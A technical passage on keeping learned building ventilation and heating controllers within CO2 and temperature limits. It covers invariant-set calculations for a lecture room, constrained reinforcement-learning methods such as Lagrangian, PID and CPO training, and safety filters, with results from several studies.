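The owner also has to decide what the limit is for. ASHRAE states that the 2025 editions of its ventilation standards contain no CO2 limits based on health or comfort, and that the control setpoints should not be used as indicators of air quality. These setpoints track body odour, which people produce roughly in proportion to CO2. The 2023 addendum therefore rules out CO2-based control in laboratories, where other contaminants matter, and in health-care spaces with an unknown number of infectious people. Slides from the Air Infiltration and Ventilation Centre (AIVC) present a review of CO2 guidelines worldwide, which found that few give evidence for their limits and that most of the evidence concerns odour.

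Limits meant to protect health directly are much higher. Building Enclosure's *Is this a story that you can relate to?*, a trade-press article, gives 5,000 ppm as the upper limit of regular safe exposure and refers to an eight-hour average occupational limit. Averaging over eight hours permits large peaks. If a room is at 6,660 ppm for one hour and at the outdoor level of 420 ppm for the other seven, its average is only 1,200 ppm. Averaging also complicates the proof, since the controller's state must include a record of the past eight hours.

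A limit on the average concentration is no use for explosive gas, because methane can ignite in a moment. The gas and oxygen limits in the mine study described earlier have to hold at every instant. Road tunnels need two separate requirements. The NSW Chief Scientist's *Road Tunnel Ventilation Systems* distinguishes normal operation, with free-flowing or congested traffic, from incidents likely to produce smoke, and each has its own design parameters. A proof that a policy keeps exhaust gases within limits in normal traffic therefore does not cover a fire, in which the variable, the bound and the disturbances are all different.

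### Finding the states that a controller can hold

Suppose the owner of the lecture room chooses 1,200 ppm as a hard limit, but the room now has a smaller fan, with a maximum of 3 ACH. Whether the fan is large enough depends on whether the safe set contains a robust controlled invariant set. This is a set R in which every state x has an available action u that keeps the next state f(x, u, w) in R for every disturbance w within the stated bounds. Unlike a robust invariant set, which is defined for a particular controller, it only requires that a suitable controller exists, so an engineer can look for it before choosing or training a controller.

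The standard computation starts with the whole safe set, S₀, and repeatedly removes the states from which no action is safe:

Sₖ₊₁ = { x in Sₖ : some action u gives f(x, u, w) in Sₖ for every w }

*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* describes Sₖ as the set of states from which a controller can keep the system within its limits for at least k steps. Each set lies inside the previous one. If two consecutive sets are equal, that set is invariant and contains every other robust controlled invariant set. If a set is empty, no controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

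With 150 people in the room and a controller that acts every five minutes, the best the controller can do is run the fan at 3 ACH throughout, which takes the room towards 1,461 ppm. The room must start at or below 1,126 ppm to be at or below 1,200 ppm after one step, so the first round removes all higher concentrations from the set. The next four rounds lower the upper end to 1,031, 908, 751 and 550 ppm. The sixth would lower it to 291 ppm, which is below the outdoor level, so the set is empty. Even a room that starts full of fresh air exceeds the limit after 28 minutes with the fan at maximum from the start.

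Stopping the computation after three rounds would have been misleading. It shows a plausible safe range up to 908 ppm at that point, but a room that starts at that level is guaranteed to stay within the limit for only 15 minutes. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) show in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* that this problem is general. The intermediate sets are usually not invariant, so a controller derived from them is not guaranteed to keep the system within its limits. One of their two methods avoids this problem by tolerating an arbitrarily small violation. This works well for CO2, because an engineer can compute with a limit of 1,195 ppm, tolerate a violation of up to 5 ppm, and still stay within 1,200 ppm.

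### How many people the fan can serve

At 1,200 ppm, a fan running at 3 ACH removes 3 × 780 = 2,340 ppm an hour. Each person adds 20.8 ppm an hour, so the fan can hold the limit for at most 112 people. If attendance never exceeds 112, the first round of the calculation removes nothing from the safe set, so the calculation ends there and the entire set is controlled invariant.

This assumes that the fan responds immediately. If the fan is off and takes five minutes to deliver air after being switched on, the state must include the time left until the air arrives. With 112 people and no ventilation, CO2 rises by 39 ppm a minute, so it must be at or below 1,161 ppm when the air is one minute away and 1,122 ppm when it is two minutes away. After five rounds the set stops shrinking, and the controller has to switch the fan on at about 1,005 ppm. If it reads the sensor only once every five minutes,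 it has to act on any reading above about 811 ppm, because the next reading may come too late. A sensor error of up to 75 ppm lowers either threshold by 75 ppm.

An addendum to ASHRAE's guideline on control sequences (ASHRAE, 2024) describes a rule that starts to increase ventilation only when CO2 is within 200 ppm of the maximum, which means at 1,000 ppm if the limit is 1,200 ppm. The slow fan must be ordered to full airflow by 1,005 ppm, so a rule that only begins a gradual increase at 1,000 ppm would be too late for 112 people.

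With 150 people the controller has no safe action, so the requirement must specify a fallback. The natural choice is full airflow and a warning to the operator. The fallback can have its own guarantee: with up to 150 people the concentration stays below 1,461 ppm, and if attendance then drops to 75, full airflow brings the room back to 1,200 ppm within 14 minutes. The complete requirement might read as follows.

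| Part of the requirement | Lecture room with a 3 ACH fan |
|---|---|
| Variable and bound | Total CO2 concentration, at most 1,200 ppm |
| Measuring position | 0.9 to 1.8 m above the floor, with the air assumed to be mixed |
| Averaging period | None; the bound holds at every instant |
| Disturbances | Up to 112 people, each exhaling at most 18 litres of CO2 an hour; outdoor air at most 420 ppm |
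| Equipment | Full airflow within five minutes of the order |
| Sensor | Continuous reading, error at most 75 ppm |
| Exceptions | More than 112 people, or a failed sensor |
| Fallback | Full airflow and a warning; at most 1,461 ppm with up to 150 people |

The assumption about mixing is the weakest entry because the worst spot in the classroom simulation was so far from the mean. The owner can also change the bound instead of the fan. A room designed for 150 people under the ASHRAE addendum has a C_max of 1,600 ppm and a design airflow of about 2.7 ACH, which the 3 ACH fan can supply.

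### A test on a real ventilation system

The lecture-room calculation needed only one check at the edge of the safe set, because more people always raise the concentration and more fresh air always lowers it. Systems like this, in which each influence always acts in the same direction, are called monotone. Meyer, Nazarpour and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Implementation of UFAD Regulation based on Robust Controlled Invariance*, used this property, without reinforcement learning, to control temperature in a small-scale model of a four-room flat with fans that blow cool air up through the floor. Their test checks that no room gets warmer at the upper temperature limits with the hottest disturbances and the fans at maximum, and that no room gets cooler at the lower limits with the coldest disturbances and the fans off.

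The disturbances were the doors between the rooms, the surrounding temperatures, and lamps that stood in for people and computers. Meyer and colleagues assumed 27 to 30 °C for the ceiling and the outside, based on observation. They regulated the underfloor air to 17 °C, but the coolers could not hold that temperature when all the fans ran, so the team allowed for a range of 17 to 21 °C. Such a bound is easy to get wrong because the controller's actions affect the disturbance. Data recorded with one fan running would have given too narrow a range.

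They then computed the lowest upper limits the equipment could hold, which were 26.1, 26.2, 29.0 and 28.1 °C for the four rooms. The third room was the smallest, and a lamp heated it more than the others, so a limit of 28 °C could not be guaranteed there. They chose upper limits of 29, 28, 30 and 29 °C and ran the flat through a schedule of lamps and doors for over an hour, including periods with everything on and with everything off. All four temperatures stayed within their ranges.

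Meyer and colleagues write only that they can "almost claim" invariance. The schedule covered the extremes of the lamps and doors, but possibly not the extreme surrounding temperatures at the same time. Their model also left out some effects, such as a fan in one room pushing air through an open door against the expected direction. The experiment is still useful evidence for learned ventilation control, because the result only requires maximum ventilation at the upper limit and none at the lower, and a neural network could control the fans in between. *Robust controlled invariance for monotone systems*, a later account of the work, adds a method for bringing the temperatures into the set when they start outside it.

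### Using the set in training

Chemical engineers have trained policies with such a set. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated stirred-tank reactor in which a reaction releases heat. The state is the reactant's concentration and the temperature, which must stay between 345 and 355 K, and the action is the coolant temperature. The set is useful here because many states within the limits lead to a violation whatever the coolant temperature. No one appears to have done the same for ventilation.

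More influences act on the reactor than on a lecture room, so its invariant set has to be found numerically. Decardi-Nelson and Liu (2020) developed the algorithm used for this in *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems*. The algorithm divides the safe set into cells and draws an arrow from each cell to every cell that the system could reach in one step. It then discards cells from which every path eventually leads out of the safe set, splits the remaining cells and repeats. After any finite number of rounds, the remaining set is still too large to be invariant. A second version adds a small artificial disturbance and stops once the set barely shrinks, which gives a set that is slightly too small but usable for control. In their examples, Decardi-Nelson and Liu tested ten points per cell and five control inputs. A strict proof would need bounds on the behaviour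 of the whole cell, which can be computed with interval arithmetic, an alternative they mention.

Bo and colleagues used the set in three ways during training. Each step earned 10,000 points if the next state was in the set and lost 1,000 if it was not. Every simulated run started inside the set. When an action took the reactor out of the set, the simulator returned to the previous state so that the policy could try again, instead of continuing a run that had already failed.

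They trained 20 policies this way for 10,000 runs of 200 steps each, then tested each policy on another 10,000 runs without further learning. On average, the policies left the set in 8.42% of runs, compared with 34.30% for policies trained on the ordinary limits. With five times as much training, the figures were 4.84% and 14.58%, so using the set reduced exits more than training five times as long on the ordinary limits did. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the test counted leaving the set as a failure and only one group had been trained to stay in it. But this was the largest such set, so a policy that leaves it will go on to violate the real limits.

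Even with an exact model and a reward built from the correct set, the 20 policies left the set in 0.02% to 13.90% of runs. Knowing the set sped up learning but did not guarantee that the reactor would stay inside it. The guarantee came from a supervisor that checked each action before the reactor received it. With the supervisor, none of the 10,000 runs left the set. With random disturbances, the supervisor had to consider the worst disturbance as well as the predicted next state. When Bo and colleagues omitted the worst disturbance from the check, 0.28% of runs left the set. The full check took 0.20 seconds on average, and the reactor needed a new action every 6 seconds.

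The accompanying theorem assumes that the set is known and that the policy has unlimited time to retrain whenever the supervisor rejects an action. A real controller has to act before the next step, so *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control* (Bo, Yin and Liu, 2023), an earlier version of the work, adds a table of stored safe actions to use when retraining takes too long. For the lecture room, the table would need only one entry, full airflow.

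The trained policies also stayed further from the limit than necessary. When Bo and colleagues also rewarded economic performance, the best steady state was at 354.98 K, almost at the limit, but the policies settled far from it. A ventilation policy could similarly lose energy savings by keeping CO2 too far below the limit.

### Several zones

A reactor with two state variables is about the smallest such problem. Decardi-Nelson and Liu (2022), in *An efficient implementation of graph-based invariant set algorithm*, found that time and memory depend mainly on the number of cells. Splitting only the cells near the boundary made the computation about 8 times faster for the same kind of reactor, and parallel processing made it about 3 times faster. Adding zones quickly cancels these gains. With cells 10 ppm wide, one room has 78 cells between 420 and 1,200 ppm. Seven zones, the number served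 by the air-handling unit in British Columbia, have 78⁷ cells, or about 18 trillion, without counting temperature. For linear systems, *Robust MPC for Large-scale Linear Systems* (2025) reports that computing robust invariant sets is almost always intractable in practice with five or more state variables.

Monotone systems allow a shortcut. If a state is safe, so is every state with less CO2, and the computer therefore only has to store the highest safe level in one zone for each combination of levels in the others. In *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026) used this to process three-dimensional grids of 10⁹ cells in under 50 milliseconds and 10¹⁴ cells in under two minutes. That is fast enough to recompute the set when conditions change. But the shortcut removes only one dimension. Seven zones would still need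 78⁶ stored levels, about a hundred times as many as the 10¹⁴-cell grid would need if its sides were equal.

Another option is to restrict the set's shape. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends zonotopes, which are polytopes symmetric about a centre point, because they are efficient to compute with in large systems. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that general polytopes can represent larger invariant sets but take more computation. In ventilation, the symmetry can exclude safe states. If two rooms cannot both be near the limit, a symmetric set centred in the middle of the range must also exclude the state in which both rooms are full of fresh air.

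A set that is too small increases energy use or reduces capacity. If an approximation allowed the lecture room only 1,100 ppm, 75 people would need 15% more air, and the 3 ACH fan could serve 97 people instead of 112. For an audience of 112, the approximation would yield no invariant set, although one exists.

Sharing a fan causes a further difficulty. Suppose two identical lecture rooms share a fan, with 112 people between them, and both are at 1,200 ppm. A controller that knows how many people are in each room can divide the air to hold both limits. Without those counts it cannot, because all 112 people could be in either room, and that room would need all the air. A robust controlled invariant set requires one action that works for every disturbance, not a different action for each. Decardi-Nelson and Liu (2020) define it that way, but in the proof for their usable set they choose the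 action after the disturbance is known. Their guarantee is therefore better suited to a building that counts the people in each room than to one that only measures CO2.

The simplest remedy is to give each zone a fixed share of the air, so that one check per zone replaces the search through trillions of cells. Each of the two lecture rooms would get 1.5 ACH and could hold 56 people without any counting. This is less flexible, since the fan could no longer serve 112 people in one room while the other stood empty.

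## Training with constraints

To choose a penalty weight by hand, a developer has to know how much compliance reduces reward in every state. In constrained training, the developer instead sets a limit on violations, and the training program finds the weight. Lagrangian training, the best-known family of these methods, bounds only an average over many runs, so any single run can exceed the limit. The HVAC review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues is therefore too generous in listing it among the hard-constraint mechanisms proposed to replace penalties.

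### From a budget to a price

A CMDP starts from an ordinary learning problem with states s, actions a, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state, a distribution of starting states, a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, add one or more cost functions c(s, a), each with a limit d. With a single cost, a policy π has an expected reward and an expected cost:

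J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The task is to find the policy with the highest J_R among those with J_C ≤ d. In the lecture room, r could be minus the fans' energy use, and c the number of ppm above 1,200.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a series of ordinary learning problems. It puts a price λ ≥ 0, called the multiplier, on every unit of cost above the budget:

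L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

For a policy within its budget, the lowest value of L over all λ is J_R, at λ = 0. For a policy over its budget, L falls without limit as λ grows. The policy that maximises this lowest value therefore solves the constrained problem.

Finding that policy directly is hard, so the method reverses the order. It fixes λ first and looks for the best policy at that price. Since J_R − λJ_C is just the expected discounted sum of r − λc, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. Call the resulting maximum D(λ). It is never below the best reward attainable within the budget, because every policy within the budget has L ≥ J_R. The tightest bound of this kind comes from the λ that makes D smallest. The slope of D at λ is d − J_C, where J_C is the cost of the best policy at that price, and a step downhill gives the update

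λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

with a step size η. In practice the program does not wait for the best policy. It improves the policy a little, estimates J_C from simulated runs, adjusts λ and repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the cost is over budget and can fall once the policy has become conservative.

### What the theorems require

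Reversing the order could in principle give the wrong answer, since the smallest D(λ) might be higher than the best reward attainable within the budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two are equal if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below d (Slater's condition). The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. In these terms, reward and cost are linear and any mixture of two attainable sets of frequencies is also attainable, so the problem becomes a linear programme.

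The theorem does not show how to find the policy, because finding the best policy for each penalty weight is intractable in general. Restricting the policy to a neural network adds an error, which shrinks as the network becomes able to approximate arbitrary policies more closely. In *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022) prove a convergence rate for one method. After T updates, the expected cost exceeds its limit by at most an amount proportional to 1/((1 − γ)²√T), so halving this bound takes four times as many updates. The result assumes exact estimates and expected future rewards that are nearly linear in known features. If they are only roughly linear, some excess may remain however many updates are made.

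A budget of zero breaks Slater's condition whenever the cost cannot be negative, because no policy can then have a cost below the budget. A zero budget is still tempting because a policy that met it exactly would have almost no chance of violating the limit under the simulated conditions. A non-negative cost averages zero only if practically every run has a cost of zero.

The theorem also covers only one set of transition probabilities, whereas the lecture-room requirement covers any attendance up to 112 people. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is no longer zero once the constraint has to hold for a range of transition probabilities. The best Lagrange multiplier may then lead to a policy that is not optimal for the constrained problem.

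### Within budget on average, far over on rare days

Even a perfect solution of a CMDP can exceed the limit by a wide margin. Suppose the lecture room with the original 10 ACH fans has 75 people on 99 days in 100 and 150 people on the remaining day, and the policy can tell from its CO2 sensor which kind of day it is. Holding 1,200 ppm takes 2.0 ACH on ordinary days and 4.0 ACH on the crowded day. Let the cost be the day's steady-state excess above 1,200 ppm, and let the budget be an average of 3 ppm per day.

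If each air change per hour (ACH) reduces the reward by e, the multiplier settles at about e/370. This is large enough to keep the room within the limit on ordinary days, which requires at least e/390, but not on the crowded day, which requires at least e/195. The best policy therefore supplies 2.0 ACH on ordinary days and 2.9 ACH on the crowded day, when the concentration settles at 1,500 ppm. The average excess is then exactly the 3 ppm that the budget allows.

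This policy is already optimal. Each ppm of excess saves more air in a fuller room, so using the whole budget on crowded days saves the most air. The saving is only about half a percent of the average airflow.

The result would be worse if the constraint counted five-minute steps above the limit instead of ppm. An allowed average of one step a day would let the policy leave the fans at their minimum throughout the crowded day, because 96 steps above the limit on one day in a hundred average only 0.96 a day.

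*Saute RL* (2022) measured the tail of the cost distribution during training in a robotics benchmark where a simulated car drives to goals among hazards. Without any constraint, the average cost per run was 19.9 and the 99th percentile was 68. Lagrangian training reduced the average to 16.7 but the 99th percentile only to 64. A variant that constrains the average cost of the worst runs reduced the overall average to 1.0, but the 99th percentile was still 39. *Saute RL* proposes adding the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can respond to it. With this method, the average was 0.2 and the 99th percentile was zero.

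### Damping the multiplier

The Lagrangian update adds up past violations in the same way as the integral term of a PID loop, and it overshoots for the same reason. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, build on an analysis from 1988 by John Platt and Alan Barr. With a single policy parameter x, let f(x) be minus the reward and g(x) the cost minus the budget. Training moves x at the rate −f′ − λg′ and λ at the rate αg. Differentiating the first expression and substituting the second gives

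d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + α g g′ = 0, where A = f″ + λg″

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction A. If reward and cost are both linear, A is zero and the policy oscillates across the limit forever. If λ responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated one, the friction increases by βg′², where β is the strength of the response to the current violation. This term is never negative, so it never reduces the friction.

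The full rule of Stooke and colleagues is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

where Δ is J_C − d, I is its running total (kept at or above zero) and ∂ is the latest rise in J_C, or zero if J_C fell. In simulations of a four-legged robot, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and the derivative term removed the overshoot. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but the robot then earned less reward because λ jumped between extremes. Stooke and colleagues argue that the 1988 convergence result carries over to their additions, but they leave a rigorous analysis and the choice of constants to future work.

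The PID rule was hard to tune in later tests. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the violation rate on a car-pushing task rose from 51% to 99.8% when the derivative constant fell from 1 to 0.001. On a second task, it stayed above 99% at every setting. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training despite extensive tuning. On the car task, PID training had a lower average cost (13.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83) than training without a constraint.

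Violations during training harm nobody if the policy is trained in a simulator. Oscillation still matters because the developer installs the policy that exists when training stops. If the cost is still oscillating at that point, the installed policy may exceed the cost limit.

A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight in every state, although the lecture room needs twice as much weight when it is full as during an ordinary lecture. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second network to set a separate multiplier for each state. Such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier, partly because they also raise the weight in safe states close to dangerous ones. The method adds an immediate response to violations to counteract the oscillation.

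### Limiting each update

In Lagrangian training, only the final policy has to meet the budget. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, aims to keep every intermediate policy close to it. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that satisfy two conditions: their estimated cost is within the budget, and they differ from the current policy by at most δ on a statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the program solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

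J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected change in future cost, across all states, from taking one action under the new policy and then following the old one.

The bound is very loose for typical values. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε is 1,400. If each step above the limit counts as 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 for any policy, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07.

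The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem by estimating costs from samples and replacing the constraint with a linear approximation. When no nearby policy appears to meet the budget, it takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), this recovery is often difficult and may not always work well. Achiam and colleagues compensated for the approximation errors by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state to the cost.

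In the robot simulations in "Constrained Policy Optimization", CPO held the cost close to its limit, whereas Lagrangian training often over- or under-corrected. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method stayed near the limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Fixed penalties did worse. A weight of 1 led to massive violations, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. Controlling the cost during training matters most when the training takes place on real equipment, which is rare in ventilation.

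### Log barriers

Barrier methods add a term to the objective that grows steeply as the cost approaches the budget. With x = J_C − d, the classic term is −(1/μ) log(−x), which is undefined once x reaches zero. A new neural network often starts out over budget, so Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*, use a version that continues as a straight line:

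ψ(x) = −(1/μ) log(−x) if x ≤ −1/μ²

ψ(x) = μx − (1/μ) log(1/μ²) + 1/μ otherwise

The two pieces have the same value and the same slope, μ, where they meet. Suppose that every extra unit of cost gains p units of reward. If p is less than μ, the best policy stays 1/(μp) below the budget and loses 1/μ units of reward by doing so. If p is greater than μ, the straight line is too shallow to keep the policy within budget, as with any penalty weight that is too small. A large μ narrows the margin and makes the limit harder to break, but it also makes the slope change abruptly near the limit, which can destabilise training. Stooke and colleagues note that earlier barrier methods for reinforcement learning are provably suboptimal and usually require a policy that starts within its budget.

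Zhang and colleagues trained policies to run heat pumps in simulated buildings with as little energy as possible while keeping rooms above a minimum temperature. Their method trains two networks to predict future cost and uses the higher prediction, because a single network tends to underestimate it. They conclude that the method balanced energy use and comfort better than other constrained methods. A version of the study appeared at the European Control Conference in July 2026.

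### Comfort as a cost and as a constraint

The studies so far compare training methods, but a building owner also needs to know whether a constraint works better than a well-chosen weight. The most direct comparison concerns heating, not ventilation. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a 192-square-metre house in Brussels with a 15 kW heat pump, floor heating and no cooling. The controller sets the speed of the heat pump's compressor every 15 minutes. It should keep the temperature within 0.5 to 3 K of 22.5 °C when the family is at home, and within 3 to 10 K otherwise; the exact limit varies within these ranges. Violations are measured in kelvin-hours (K h), the number of kelvins outside the band added up over time.

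In the soft versions, the controller minimises energy plus w times the violation. Liebeskind and colleagues tested MPC and two actor-critic learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, at twelve values of w spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.02 to 2. For the hard versions, they gave MPC a weight of 1,000 and the learning algorithms a Lagrangian multiplier with a budget of zero and a ceiling of 100. They also trained both learning algorithms with a fixed weight of 100. They trained each learned controller five times from different random seeds. The results are averages over three 14-day test periods outside summer, with the standard deviation over seeds.

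| Controller | Energy, kWh/m² | Violation, K h |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PI controller | 2.50 | 59.06 |
| Soft MPC, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 |
| Soft SAC, w = 2 | 2.11 ± 0.03 | 13.06 ± 5.86 |
| Soft DDPG, w = 2 | 2.13 ± 0.03 | 14.29 ± 6.55 |
| Soft SAC, w = 100 | 3.10 ± 0.06 | 3.80 ± 0.29 |
| Soft DDPG, w = 100 | 2.83 ± 0.10 | 5.17 ± 0.39 |
| Hard MPC | 2.30 | 4.34 |
| Hard SAC (Lagrangian) | 2.81 ± 0.03 | 7.49 ± 3.31 |
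| Hard DDPG (Lagrangian) | 2.76 ± 0.10 | 12.65 ± 6.02 |

Every hard version violated the band. Compared with the soft version at w = 2, hard MPC used 6.8% more energy and reduced the violation by 33%. Hard SAC used 33% more energy for a 43% reduction. Hard DDPG used 30% more energy for an 11% reduction, which is much smaller than the variation between seeds and may be due to chance.

The choice of weight mattered more than the choice of algorithm. At the lowest weights, the best-scoring option was not to heat at all, and the violation reached 2,390 K h. Energy use changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. From 0.375 to 2, the energy use of the learned controllers rose by only 5% and 9%, while their violations fell by a factor of about seven. For the whole house, avoiding one K h took less than 0.6 kWh at weights between 0.05 and 0.4. Going from w = 2 to the hard version took far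 more energy, about 13 kWh per K h avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG.

The study covers one house in one climate, with perfect forecasts. MPC also had more information than the learned controllers, including forecasts of the heat from people and appliances.

### Why the multiplier reached its ceiling

In all ten Lagrangian runs, the multiplier ended at its ceiling of 100. With d = 0 the update becomes λ ← λ + ηJ_C, and since the violation J_C is never negative, λ can only rise. It would stop rising if the violations disappeared, but they can't, because some simulated runs start outside the band and the house has no way to cool down when it is too warm. For example, if a run starts 2 K too cold and the house warms by 0.5 K an hour at full power, it takes at least four hours to reach the band and accumulates at least 4 K h of violation under any policy.

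The learned controllers therefore use more energy largely because of the ceiling. Liebeskind and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the increase depends on their choice of 100, and a ceiling of 10 or 1,000 could have given a different figure. MPC is less sensitive because, above a certain threshold, a larger weight no longer changes its plan when the band is attainable. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 changed its energy use by only 0.7%.

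The learned controllers with a fixed weight of 100 violated the band less than the Lagrangian ones, although the multiplier ended at the same value. One likely reason is that the multiplier was lower early in training. Another is that Liebeskind and colleagues chose the training settings differently. For the Lagrangian controllers, they looked for the settings that used the least energy while violating the band no more than the standard PI controller did, which is a lenient limit. For the fixed weight, they minimised energy plus 100 times the violation.

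Zero budgets have caused trouble in other studies too. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the cost limit on robot navigation tasks to zero instead of the usual 25, and the Lagrangian methods trained unstably and earned little reward.

### A small positive budget

*Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies* (Sanchez and Cai, 2025) applied CPO to the cooling of a simulated 100-square-metre office. The simulation was fitted to data from a building in West Lafayette, Indiana. Electricity cost 22.2 cents per kWh from noon to 6 pm and 7.7 cents at other times, so a controller could save money by cooling the building before noon. The temperature had to stay between 21.5 and 23.5 °C during working hours and between 20.5 and 24.5 °C otherwise.

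The table compares one month of results for CPO, MPC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard unconstrained method, with PPO run at several penalty weights. The CPO results are averaged over ten seeds. A violation of one °C-step means the temperature was 1 °C outside the band for 15 minutes.

| Controller | Saving on the bill, % | Energy, kWh | Violation, °C-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, lowest energy use | 0 (reference) | 184.1 | none |
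| MPC, lowest bill | 22.5 | 192.7 | none |
| PPO, weight 0.1 | 25.9 | 190.2 | 121.4 |
| PPO, weight 1 | 9.0 | 204.9 | 5.5 |
| PPO, weight 10 | 8.4 | 217 | 0.36 |
| CPO, neural network | 12.3 | 220.2 | 4.2 |
| CPO, linear policy | 16.1 | 240.1 | 1.3 |

CPO with a linear policy saved almost twice as much as PPO with a weight of 10, and its violation was still small, though not the lowest. It used 30% more energy than the reference because it precooled the building so much. MPC planned with an exact copy of the simulated building, so its results are the best any controller could achieve without violations. The neural-network policies varied widely between seeds, with one of the best saving 20% and one of the worst 11%.

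Sanchez and Cai also varied the budget d from 0 to 5. At zero, training became unstable because the algorithm used its updates to reduce violations and stopped lowering the bill. A budget of 0.1 was enough to fix this. Learning a reasonable policy took more than ten months of simulated operation, which is too long to train from scratch in an occupied office.

### When to train with constraints

Constrained training is the right choice when the requirement is a total or an average, such as a maximum number of kelvin-hours of discomfort per season, and some policy can meet it with some margin. It is not sufficient for limits that must hold at every instant, such as a mine's methane limit, but it can produce a policy that a safety filter rarely has to correct.

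Before training, the developer can find the smallest feasible budget by running the most protective policy, such as full ventilation, from the same starting states. Any violation that remains is unavoidable, so the budget d must be larger than that amount. Alternatively, every run can start in a state that allows the system to stay within the limit, as in the reactor study by Bo and colleagues.

When the owner hasn't settled on a budget, training with a range of fixed weights may be more useful. In the heat-pump study, one training run took 10 to 13 minutes, so twelve weights would take about two hours once the other settings were fixed. These runs would show the whole trade-off between energy and comfort, while a Lagrangian run gives a single point on it. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) stress that the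 results of Lagrangian methods depend crucially on the multiplier, so a developer should record its value throughout training.

If the multiplier keeps rising, or stays at its ceiling while the cost is over budget, the budget may be infeasible or the policy may not be learning. If the multiplier and the cost oscillate, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind, the update needs damping. One successful run is weak evidence that another will succeed when results differ widely between seeds. In the heat-pump study, the standard deviation of the Lagrangian controllers' violations was almost half the mean.

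The developer should also compare the predicted violations, which drive the multiplier, with the measured ones. For the Lagrangian SAC controllers, the network that predicts future violations gave values between 15.5 and 20.1 at the end of training, while their average violation in the test periods corresponds to a discounted total of about 2.2. Training runs that started outside the band may explain some of the difference, but the network may also overestimate violations, which would keep pushing the multiplier up.

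A policy can pass all of these checks and still fail on rare days. The developer should therefore freeze the policy, run it on many new simulated days, and report the worst results alongside the average, with separate results for crowded days.

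## Correcting unsafe actions before they reach the equipment

In the reactor study by Bo and colleagues, policies trained with the correct safe set still left it at times, but none did once a supervisor checked each action. Such a supervisor, called a safety filter, takes the measured state and the policy's proposed action, and sends the equipment either that action or a corrected one. The safety proof concerns the filter and the model of the plant, so it holds for any policy, however badly trained. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, point out that keeping a system within its limits is generally easier than controlling it well. It therefore makes sense to prove that the system stays within its limits and to use learning to control it well.

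### Fallback and projection

The simplest filter replaces an unsafe action with a fallback. It predicts every state that the proposed action could lead to under the stated disturbances. If all of them lie in a robust controlled invariant set, the filter passes the action through unchanged. Otherwise it runs a controller that engineers have already shown to be safe. This takes little computation because the filter needs only one safe action per state, but that action may be far from the one the policy proposed.

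Projection stays as close to the proposal as it can. Let R be the invariant set, f the model, w the disturbance and u_prop the proposed action. The filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖ over u

subject to f(x, u, w) in R for every w within the stated bounds

Take the lecture room with its original 10 ACH fans, 75 people and a reading of 1,100 ppm. The policy acts every five minutes and proposes 0.5 ACH. The filter predicts the next reading by extending the current rate of change over the whole step:

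C_next = C + (g − a(C − 420))/12

With g = 1,562 ppm per hour, this gives 1,202 ppm, so the filter rejects the proposal. The exact solution is slightly lower, at 1,199.7 ppm, because ventilation removes more CO2 as the concentration rises.

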